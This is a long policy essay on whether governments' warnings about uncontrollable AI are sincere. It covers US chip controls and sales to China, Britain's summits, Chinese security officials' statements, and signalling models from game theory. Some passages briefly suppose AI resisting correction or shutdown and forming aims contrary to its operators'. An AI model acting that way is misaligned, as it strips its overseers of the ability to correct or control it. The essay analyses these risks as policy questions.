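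Published reasons are an incomplete record of motives. Officials had to tie the controls to national security or foreign policy, which is easier to do with nuclear weapons than with a loss of control over AI that hasn't happened yet. So they might have left loss of control out even if it worried them. But an unstated worry could not support the charge that they used alarm to win support for the controls, because alarm has to be expressed to have that effect.

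### Security or economic containment?

The broader Chinese complaint, that Washington uses security as cover for holding back China's economy, is harder to dismiss. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis (Kot, 2025), contrasts American officials' statements with their critics' views. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in November 2022 that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen later denied that the controls aimed to stifle Chinese modernisation. One critic thought the controls would do far more economic damage than the stated military concerns could justify.

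If Kot is right, officials' honest fear of the Chinese army could have produced rules that look like economic warfare. He argues that governments find it harder to judge a rival's intentions when they can't tell its civilian technology from its military technology. Xi has tied Chinese companies more closely to the state and the army, so American officials lost confidence that sales to civilians wouldn't also supply soldiers. They moved from blocking particular buyers to restricting the whole country. The bureau likewise complained in 2022 that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made restricted uses harder to identify. Kot warns that he studied only one case. Officials could also have had this fear and still welcomed the economic effects.

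Triolo is more sceptical of the military case. He says there is no evidence that any army has gained a decisive new capability from generative AI, and that Washington did no cost-benefit analysis before the 2022 rule. Triolo works for a consultancy that advises businesses on China, so his clients may have a stake in looser rules. He also recalls Sullivan saying in autumn 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in key technologies.

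The January 2025 rule cites a 2018 law under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. If leadership counts as security, it is hard to separate protecting American security from slowing Chinese technology, as Yellen did. But officials who wanted to preserve the American lead also had no need to invent a fear of AI, because the law already let them call the lead a security interest.

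### Did officials hide a fear of AI?

Some accounts suggest almost the opposite of the Chinese charge. In these accounts, officials imposed the controls because they were privately worried about advanced AI, and used ordinary military security as a pretext.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that fears about AGI partly drove the Biden administration's controls. Citing WIRED, it traces the key work to a small group that included Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) at Oxford. Chhabra and Buchanan became technology advisers at the White House.

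According to the article, some in the administration came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to the first country to build it. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from building it first, and that chips were the way to do it. Axios reporters, whom Transformer quotes, heard much the same from senior Biden officials in January 2025.

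The first chip rule came out a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and these ideas spread after that release. They could explain why officials kept tightening the controls, but they are a weaker explanation for the first rule. The evidence about why that rule was introduced comes mostly from the careers of the people behind it. Matheny's research makes it plausible that he feared uncontrollable AI, but he had also worked for a national commission on AI that called for tighter controls because of China's progress.

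More importantly, these officials reportedly feared that China would build very powerful AI and use it successfully. Triolo describes the same argument, that the winner of the race gains a decisive military advantage. That argument holds only if the winner can control what it builds. A system that ignored Chinese orders would give Beijing no advantage, though it might still endanger everyone.

An official could have supported chip controls out of fear of losing control of AI. A larger lead might let American laboratories work more carefully, because they would worry less about China overtaking them. Transformer names no official who gave this reason. It discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported research groups that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. Its willingness to criticise people close to its own funder makes it somewhat more credible,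 but memos from 2022 would be better evidence of what officials feared.

### Selling the chips after all

Later sales to China are another test of the official reasons. Under the 2022 rule, officials would refuse most licences by default. In April 2025 the Trump administration applied the same policy to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Yet on 8 December, Trump announced that China could buy the more powerful H200 and a similar chip from AMD if the American government received a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra reported.

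The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay American orders, that the buyer will keep out unauthorised users, and that an independent laboratory will test the chips. For each type of chip, they may ship China at most half as many as they ship for use in the United States, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply. The bureau wrote that the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". None of the main conditions requires the buyer to develop AI safely.

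The bureau has since approved many sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads it, pressed his staff to clear H200 exports faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In November 2026 a House committee released records of licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to export. The licences covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some of the approved buyers were added only after their licences had cleared.

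A licence doesn't mean that a chip reached China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in one quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Still, the licences show what the government was willing to allow.

The sales can't show that officials feigned a fear of uncontrollable AI, because officials hadn't given that fear as their reason for the controls. Their stated reasons were military, and the sales are mainly evidence of how seriously the Trump administration took those reasons. Biden's officials could still have sincerely believed that advanced chips would strengthen the Chinese army. They also accepted that American companies would lose sales, which is some evidence that they meant it.

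In May 2025 the Trump administration warned that advanced chips could help China with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. Seven months later it offered China better chips than the ones it had restricted. The fee attached to the sales doesn't make the chips less useful for designing weapons. Trump defended the new policy by citing jobs, manufacturing and benefits for taxpayers, while Kessler said the sales would strengthen America's "technology ecosystem", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The administration may never have thought the military danger very serious, or it may have decided that the money mattered more.

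It may also have changed its mind about how to protect American security. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. People who expect no sudden breakthrough have less reason to deny China chips, and they could sincerely believe that selling them is safer.

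Washington has also kept some controls. It issued the rule on remote access in the same month that Bessent said it needed no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Selling older chips while guarding newer ones fits a government that wants revenue and a lead in AI, but it fits poorly with a strong fear that Chinese laboratories will lose control of their AI. However, an official who expected the most advanced systems to escape first might worry mainly about American laboratories and see little extra danger in selling China older hardware.

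### What the companies want

Companies have their own reasons to exaggerate or dismiss danger. Nvidia, which makes money by selling chips, has called the controls "misguided". Anthropic has the opposite interest, and in a 2024 essay Amodei proposed that a group of democracies advance quickly while denying their rivals key chips. Either company may believe what it says, but it would have a financial incentive to say it even if it didn't.

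Several companies have used fear of China to oppose AI safety rules. In 2024 California legislators considered a bill to make developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would help China take the lead, according to Transformer. A group funded by Meta later ran advertisements about the race with China while campaigning against state AI laws. These campaigns inflated or emphasised the Chinese threat to avoid precautions, so they are hardly examples of feigned concern about uncontrollable AI.

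Xiao worries that American AI companies are becoming gatekeepers that can use national security to keep out competitors. This could happen even if the government's fears were sincere, because an official can believe a claim a company makes for profit. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If that official had believed Altman and repeated the warning in public, the government would have been wrong about China but not feigning concern.

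## What could alarm buy in international standing and in support at home?

A government can benefit from professing alarm even if doing so slows no rival and justifies no trade restriction. It may gain prestige abroad by bringing other countries together. At home it may win votes, or powers that its parliament would otherwise refuse. A rival's analyst has to consider these audiences, because a prime minister talking to voters may not be thinking of the rival at all.

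### What the host gains

A country can host a summit about AI without being good at AI. The host draws up the guest list and usually writes the first draft of the declaration. A danger that threatens everyone makes a summit easier to host, because every country has a reason to come and none is singled out for blame. Middle-sized countries have a further advantage as hosts, because the United States and China would each hesitate to join an AI safety plan led by the other, but both can attend a summit in London.

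A government without leading AI companies can call for strict limits at the summit and give up very little, because any limits that result will mostly affect other countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a count in which American and Chinese developers made almost 89 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024. If a rule's burden fell on developers in proportion to their output, the rest of the world combined would bear about 11 per cent of it.

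A frightened government in the same position would probably also call a summit. It has few companies of its own to restrain and little power over those abroad, so persuasion is its best tool. Hosting therefore isn't evidence of insincerity just because it demands little sacrifice, though that does make sincerity easy to imitate. An analyst can learn more from what the government does when it has no prestige to gain, such as whether it restrains the few developers it does have, or supports a good agreement that another country arranged and would get the credit for.

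### Britain, from Bletchley to Manchester

Britain is close to this position. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there warning that AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm.

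Sunak was open about the status motive. That June he had said he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, but the week before the summit he said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI.

He was also more careful than one would expect of someone inflating a danger. In the same speech he said that humanity might lose control of AI completely, but he told people not to lose sleep over it yet. He also set up a government institute to test advanced models, which has survived his departure and a change of governing party. The institute brings Britain some standing, so its survival doesn't rule out a status motive. But testing models is slow, technical work, and a government that only wanted a summit could have skipped it.

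Andy Burnham went further on 30 November 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He said countries had to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Burnham used to be mayor of Greater Manchester, so the name would help his own standing as well as Britain's.

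The compact would have four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends and is kept from bad actors. The first part directly concerns loss of control, while the last also covers misuse.

The day before, the heads of the testing institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had sent Burnham a letter about the risks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as saying that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. Burnham asked them to publish the letter. The letter gave him expert grounds for his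 warning, which makes feigned concern less likely, though a leader who wanted a dramatic speech could also have found it useful.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham prefers to agree international principles before passing a British law on AI, even though a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September. This is the most suspicious part of his position, because a law could drive away investment and annoy Washington, while principles would require almost nothing of Britain and would bring it a summit.

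But a government that was really afraid might well choose the same order, and spend its limited diplomatic influence on the countries where the dangerous systems are. A British law could do little about a model that an American company trains in Texas, and a developer that disliked the law could take its work elsewhere. The government could still pass a law in the meantime. Duties to report incidents and admit inspectors would at least apply to developers that work in Britain, and would give British diplomats an example to cite abroad.

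The latest Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, which is some evidence of sincerity. Only part of that money concerns loss of control, since much of it would be useful against ordinary hackers. Burnham's speech followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had probably enabled. He ordered an investigation of the attack and a review of every department's defences, which weakens the cynical argument that his warning about the fate of the world took attention away from that department's defences.

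Burnham's actions after the negotiations would say more about his motives. Prestige would be a poor explanation for his alarm if he imposed the compact's duties on developers in Britain even after the G20 refused it. It would be a much better explanation if he got his compact and never wrote it into British law.

### China's bid to lead

China has strong AI companies, so it needs a summit's prestige less than Britain does. It wants an equal part in writing the rules, as Lim argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026). It has looked for support mainly among developing countries, which outnumber rich ones in the United Nations and have little AI of their own.

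Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023) two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative describes AI governance as a task for all countries and warns of "unpredictable risks". It also states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. China followed it with an action plan in July 2025, and a year later Xi opened a conference in Shanghai with a speech about AI governance.

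Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency, shows how the speech linked safety to development. Xi called for human control and also urged countries to oppose both stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Xinhua's reporters added that developing countries lack computing power, data and talent, and that artificial technical barriers would widen the gap and increase the risks. They praised Xi for showing the responsibility of a major power and described the conference's documents as "international public goods".

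This argument is convenient for China because it presents American export controls as a safety problem for poor countries. The *People's Daily* stated the ambition even more openly in August, when it published Chen Zhimin (2026), *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance*, by a vice president of Fudan University.

A China that truly feared uncontrollable AI would also want developing countries to cooperate, since a dangerous system could in principle run in any of them. It might reasonably think that governments excluded from the technology would ignore the rules. The motives are easier to tell apart when acting on safety would lose China support. Many developing countries want cheap models that they can download and alter. If Beijing told them that some open models were too dangerous to release, and held back Chinese ones, it would be giving up goodwill for the sake of safety.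 It can praise both openness and human control in a speech without giving up any.

Climate policy offers a precedent for judging whether a government's alarm is sincere. China has a selfish reason to build solar panels and electric cars, because it imports so much oil and gas. But Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, points out that energy security can't explain why China also works hard to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. He concludes that Chinese policymakers sincerely believe climate change is dangerous. The desire for cleaner air in Chinese cities would also explain part of the effort, so the inference isn't conclusive. The same method can still be applied to AI, by checking whether a government makes sacrifices that its selfish motives would not explain.

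### Asking for exceptional powers

At home, alarm can help a government get powers that people would normally refuse it. Political scientists call this securitisation. Ole Wæver coined the term, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). An official says that something people value, such as the nation, faces a threat to its survival. The official then asks for measures outside the ordinary rules, for example secrecy, emergency spending or detention without trial. The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees, and the issue then leaves normal politics and the official can act with fewer constraints.

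The theory leaves open whether the threat is real and whether the official believes in it. A sincere official and one who is pretending can follow the same steps.

Uncontrollable AI suits securitisation unusually well because a government can argue that humanity's survival may be at stake and that proof might come too late to act on. It could use that argument to justify inspecting data centres, monitoring who rents computing power, making research secret or banning models that anyone can download. Some of these measures might be necessary.

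An analyst can judge a government's sincerity by comparing the powers it seeks with the danger it describes. A power to halt the training of a model fits a fear of losing control of it, but a power to remove criticism of the government from the internet does not. The analyst can also check whether the government would apply the rules to its own army and favourite companies, whether the powers expire, and whether officials were asking for them before they began to talk about AI.

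Burnham's announcement is a poor example of securitisation. He spoke of existential danger, or something near it, but mostly asked companies to be transparent and offered them the testing institute's help. The cyber security bill he promised to pass would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which is ordinary regulation.

Chinese writers go further in describing AI as a security matter. The People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) opens by claiming that AI is redrawing the boundaries of national security. If that is true, the security agencies' responsibilities grow too.

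### Worried voters

A democratic government could also profess alarm because voters already feel it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of Americans, found that large majorities were uneasy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

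Few respondents thought either party had an advantage on AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. A politician who called for human control of AI would therefore be taking a popular position not yet associated with any party.

The answers don't show that eight in ten Americans fear rogue AI. People can easily call several things very important in a poll, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He and someone who fears extinction could both applaud a speech about keeping humans in control, which makes the phrase attractive to politicians and makes it harder to tell what they mean by it.

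Mearsheimer found that democratic leaders are especially prone to inflate threats when addressing their own publics. Yet Trump mostly passed up this opportunity. Before the midterm elections on 3 November, he denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" and argued that a slowdown would help China. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi on 20 November, after the vote. A president still cares about approval ratings after an election, but a leader who feigned concern to win one would have voiced it beforehand.

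A sincere democratic leader would also respond to worried voters, so a popular warning is weak evidence either way. It is stronger evidence of belief if the leader repeats it to people who don't want to hear it, such as investors and allied governments, or sticks to it after the public loses interest. Voters who want slower AI may also dislike the consequences, such as lower growth or a fall in the stock market. A leader who accepts those consequences, and says so in advance, probably isn't just following the polls.

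The Chinese government has less need to please voters, and outsiders know less about what its citizens think. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the lack of public protest there to control rather than consent. So the lack of protest doesn't show that Chinese people are unworried about AI, and alarm in the *People's Daily* is unlikely to be a response to public demand.

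### Ministries that live off danger

An agency that guards against a danger gains when the danger looks bigger. It may get more staff, a seat in more meetings and a say over other agencies' projects. Britain's AI Security Institute has this incentive, since Burnham plans to offer its services to companies and foreign governments. But its staff also test the models, so they have better reasons for worry than most officials. People who fear AI may also be more likely to take such jobs, and they would sincerely want a larger budget to deal with it.

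In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, Lee (2026) roughly divides China's ministries into those that favour control and those that favour speed. The Ministry of State Security, which spies abroad and protects the regime at home, favours control, as does the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. The state planning commission and the industry ministry want companies and citizens to adopt AI quickly. Their national plan aims for more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

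These camps overlap, as Lee admits. The industry ministry helped write the rules on labelling AI-generated content, and all the ministries answer to the same Party leadership. Even so, the division suggests weighing a Chinese warning by which body issues it. The Ministry of State Security gains authority when officials worry about AI, so its alarm is unsurprising. A warning about loss of control from the planning commission would be more informative, because it would make the commission's own targets harder to reach.

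Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was asking for stronger national security capabilities before he wrote about AI. In April 2026 he published *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026) in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. His essay on AI followed in September. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he called for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, more research on chips and software, and faster lawmaking.

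A turf war is only a partial explanation. The essay appeared in the Cyberspace Administration's own magazine less than two weeks after an agency official listed five AI risks at a press conference, as Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported. The agency would have been unlikely to publish the essay if it saw Chen as a threat to its authority.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen listed six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial website, summarises in his order.

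| Risk | What worried Chen | Who would do the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Faked videos, rumours and automated accounts that stir up conflict | Hostile forces |
| Cyberattacks | Models that find software flaws in bulk, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos | Foreign states and organisations |
| Spying and leaks | Automated data gathering, sensitive data entered into foreign AI products, insecure AI agents | Foreign spies, careless users |
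| Unequal development | Limits on technology exports in the name of national security | Foreign governments |
| Social order | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | Nobody in particular |
| War | Algorithms that help armies find and strike targets | Rival armies |

AI that escapes its operators is not among them. Chen came closest when he mentioned AI agents that control a device and could have that control seized remotely by someone else, and opaque systems whose decisions nobody can be held responsible for. In nearly every case he described people misusing AI, or a foreign government keeping it from China.

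He began with political security, warning that rumours made with AI posed "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", in China Daily's translation. He also worried, Lee notes, that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise finds that the Party worries most that AI could weaken its hold on politics.

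There is little reason to think Chen feigned this fear. The Party has spent decades and a great deal of money controlling what Chinese people read, and a machine that produces endless persuasive text is an obvious threat to that control. His ministry's interest in more authority may have led him to inflate the danger, but the regime does face a real danger, though a different one from losing control of AI. Chen also didn't propose slowing AI down. Lee reads him as treating security as the political condition that allows development to continue.

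An American who heard only that China's security minister had demanded tighter control of AI could easily mistake Chen for an ally against runaway AI. He hardly mentions runaway AI, but that doesn't mean all Chinese talk of AI's dangers is fake.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese language makes these mistakes easier because *anquan* means both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, observers took the change as a shift towards crime and national defence, but *anquan* could be used for both names in Chinese.

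*Anquan* can also refer to the regime's hold on power or to the content of a chatbot's answers. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. The meaning can also shift within Chinese policy. In an interview the China Media Project published, a specialist pointed to the decision of a major Party meeting in 2024, which called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The phrase appeared in a section on public safety, and the specialist thought this was the first time such a senior document had used it to refer to public safety rather than content.

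A related phrase, *anquan kekong*, is usually translated as "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". In 2014 Chinese regulators used it to tell banks what computer equipment to buy. "Controllable" there meant free from foreign control, and American companies took the phrase to mean equipment from China.

The phrase is now common in writing about AI. It appears in the title of Zhang (2026), *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, which the *People's Daily* published in December. Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, uses it to cover chatbots' factual errors, misuse of data, faked videos, malicious use and systems that get out of control. A reader therefore can't tell from the phrase alone whether he is thinking of loss of control or of a faked video. His remedies make this a little clearer. He wants people to monitor high-risk systems, keep records of what they do and be ready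 to take over from them, which would make little sense as a response to political rumours.

"Human control" is also ambiguous. Xi has repeatedly called for it, and Lee asks, "whose control?" A Western safety researcher usually means that people can correct or switch off a system that misbehaves, whereas a Party official may mean that the Party decides what the system and its owners do. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might deal with a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. An official who trusted that plan could sincerely demand human control while believing that China was in no danger of losing it.

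The fear of dissent and the fear of losing control of AI overlap in practice. A Party that tolerates no rival source of power has every reason to dislike an AI that obeys nobody, and rules written to protect the regime could also restrain such a system. But the two fears can conflict. An official who fears dissent might want more powerful AI as soon as possible for surveillance and censorship, and putting AI in charge of either should make an official who fears losing control of it nervous.

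Chinese companies' experience suggests that fear of politically sensitive output has so far had more weight than fear of uncontrollable AI. Lee writes that a developer there usually worries less about how capable its model might become than about politically sensitive answers, which can bring trouble with regulators. Some people in China do work on loss of control. The Shanghai AI Lab has drawn up warning thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the Cyberspace Administration recognises the risk in its latest framework. Lee thinks the people working on it have far less authority than the security and industry ministries.

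Their fear may be spreading. According to jacquesthibs, *Qiushi* warned in November that AI might form aims contrary to what people expect of it, and that it could endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The warning might express only the journal's view, and *Qiushi* didn't call for a slowdown. But fear for the regime explains the warning less easily than it explains Chen's list, because an AI that threatened human survival would be dangerous even if it never criticized the Party.

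If a Chinese model censored itself perfectly but resisted correction in tests, regulators' response could show which fear guides them. A government afraid only of losing power might let the company release the model, but one afraid of losing control of AI would have to stop it, even if the model was China's best.

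## When does professed alarm tell a rival anything?

When a government has a motive to profess alarm, its warning is weaker evidence that it is afraid, though not always worthless. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, helps to work out how much a rival can still learn from the warning.

### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such statements can reveal. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want different actions, the sender won't reveal the exact truth, but may reveal which of several ranges it falls in.

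Suppose a government has private evidence about how dangerous AI is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its rival considers every level equally likely. The rival chooses how much to slow down, also from 0 to 1, and wants to match the danger. The government wants the rival to slow down by 0.1 more than the danger level. If the rival took the government's reports literally, the government would add 0.1 to each. The rival would then learn to subtract 0.1, the government would add more, and soon the rival could infer nothing from exact numbers.

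Two vague messages can still be credible. The government says "small" if the danger is below 0.3 and "serious" if it is above. The rival responds with a slowdown equal to the average danger in that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the government wants a slowdown of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "small", and above 0.3 the response to "serious", so it has no reason to lie.

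If $b$ is the extra slowdown the government wants, the boundary between the two messages is at $1/2 - 2b$. A government that wanted only 0.05 extra could use three messages, while one that wanted 0.25 or more could convey nothing. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general finding that talk is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

In the example with two messages, "small" narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, but "serious" leaves a range 0.7 wide. A rival therefore learns more from a government with a reason to exaggerate when that government is calm. The rival still learns something from its alarm, but can't tell whether the danger is 0.35 or 0.95.

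According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if the receiver wants exactly the same thing. At the other extreme, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver learns nothing useful, which game theorists call babbling. Babbling can also happen between governments with shared interests. If Washington ignores everything Beijing says about AI, Beijing has no reason to choose its words carefully, and Washington is then right to ignore them.

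The United States and China are between these extremes, since both would suffer if AI escaped human control but each would prefer the other to bear the burden of preventing it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that economists are wrong to assume, as they sometimes do, that people believe such talk, and also wrong to assume, as they do at other times, that people never believe it.

A shared interest in avoiding disaster doesn't make a promise believable, though. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states deciding whether to race to superintelligence face a "trust dilemma", in which both would be better off if both held back. Even a state that prefers mutual restraint but has decided to race wants its rival to hold back. In the earlier example, racing was worth 2 if the rival held back and only 1 if it raced too. So a state that plans to race will profess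 alarm and promise restraint, just as a state that meant to keep the promise would.

### Why rivals mislead each other

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments fight when a bargain would leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can get a better deal by misrepresenting them.

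In Fearon's model, one state takes some of what it and another state are disputing, and the other either accepts this or goes to war. Fearon also considers a version in which the second state first announces which interests it would fight for. Suppose the second state loses nothing by making an announcement, and some announcement would persuade the first state to take less. The second state would make that announcement whether or not it was willing to fight, so the first state would learn nothing from it. The first state therefore takes the same amount whatever it hears.

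The same reasoning applies to fear of AI if a government always wants its rival to slow down as much as possible. However great the actual danger, the government would describe it in whatever way slowed the rival most, so the rival would learn nothing from the description. The sender in Crawford and Sobel's model can convey more because it wants only a slightly stronger response than the receiver would choose if fully informed, and calling the danger "serious" would sometimes provoke a stronger response than the sender wants. An analyst should therefore ask whether the government would ever want its rival to slow down less, as it might if it relied on the rival's AI products.

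In July 1914, Germany dismissed a Russian warning that proved sincere when Russia went to war. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. According to Fearon, such statements had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. On 18 July, the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

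Fearon allows for some exceptions. Two states that deal with each other often enough in similar situations can build reputations for honesty. A government can also make a false announcement risky for itself, for example by ensuring that voters will punish it if the announcement turns out to be false.

A false public warning about AI often does some harm to the government that issues it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Most warnings about AI fall between the two. Nobody can inspect a minister's beliefs, but a minister who falsely says that a particular model resisted shutdown risks being exposed by the people who tested it. Specific claims therefore deserve more attention than general ones, although a government feigning alarm can also cite a true test result.

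### How far a warning should move an analyst

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival government fears losing control of AI. Sincere governments, which do fear it, would profess alarm 90 per cent of the time. Insincere ones, which don't, would also find alarm useful and profess it 80 per cent of the time. If the rival professes alarm, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives the chance that it is sincere:

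$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

The warning has raised the analyst's estimate by only three percentage points. If insincere governments had no motive to profess alarm and did so 10 per cent of the time, the same warning would raise the estimate to 90 per cent.

The analyst therefore needs to estimate how often a government that lacked this fear would give the same warning, which depends on who is speaking. A leading state usually has less to gain than a trailing one from feigning this fear, so other things being equal, Beijing should learn more from an American warning about loss of control than Washington learns from a Chinese one.

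An act can add much more. Suppose the government in the first case also does something that 60 per cent of sincere governments would do but only 10 per cent of insincere ones, such as stopping one of its own projects. The calculation is easier with odds, which start at 1 to 1. The warning multiplies them by $0.9/0.8$, or 1.125, and the act multiplies them by $0.6/0.1$, or 6:

$$1 \times 1.125 \times 6 = 6.75$$

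Odds of 6.75 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 87 per cent. The act alone would have raised the estimate to 86 per cent, so the warning adds only about one percentage point.

Multiplying like this assumes that sincere governments that profess alarm are as likely to perform the act as sincere governments that don't, and that the same is true among insincere ones. The assumption matters little with these numbers, because even the least favourable overlap between the statement and the act would leave the probability at 83 per cent.

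A second, independent act with the same rates would raise the analyst's estimate from 87 to about 98 per cent. But if the government did both because of a single decision to look responsible, as in a publicity campaign, the second may add nothing.

All these percentages are invented, since nobody has a sample of governments whose private fears are known. They are still useful because an analyst who uses them to judge an action convincing has to state how often a government feigning alarm would have done the same.

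### What makes a signal separate the types

A costly signal is an act that a sincere government would find worth its price and a pretender would not. Let $G_S$ be what a sincere government gains from being believed, $G_P$ what a pretender gains, and $C$ the cost of the act. The act separates them if

$$G_P < C < G_S$$

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a sincere government and 6 to a pretender. If an act means a loss of 8, only the sincere government would take it, so a rival can tell the two apart. A loss of 3 or 15 wouldn't help the rival, because both governments would accept the first and neither would accept the second.

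Now suppose the pretender gains 12 and the sincere government gains 10. Both would make a sacrifice smaller than 10, only the pretender would make one between 10 and 12, and neither would make a larger one. No size of sacrifice identifies the sincere government, so demanding a larger one doesn't help.

Whether a sincere government or a pretender gains more from being believed depends on what happens after the rival slows down. A sincere government gets relief from a danger it believes in, and perhaps a competitive advantage. A pretender that had to slow down too would get neither the relief nor much of an advantage. But if it could secretly continue and overtake its rival, being believed might be worth more to it than to a sincere government.

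The cost can also differ between the two. *Signalling*, a textbook chapter on the theory, begins with workers who use education to show their ability. As *Signalling* explains, signalling costs must differ between types for a signal to be useful. If capable workers find studying easier, a qualification can identify them even though everyone wants the same job. The condition then becomes

$$G_S > C_S \quad \text{and} \quad G_P < C_P$$

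where $C_S$ is the sincere government's cost and $C_P$ the pretender's.

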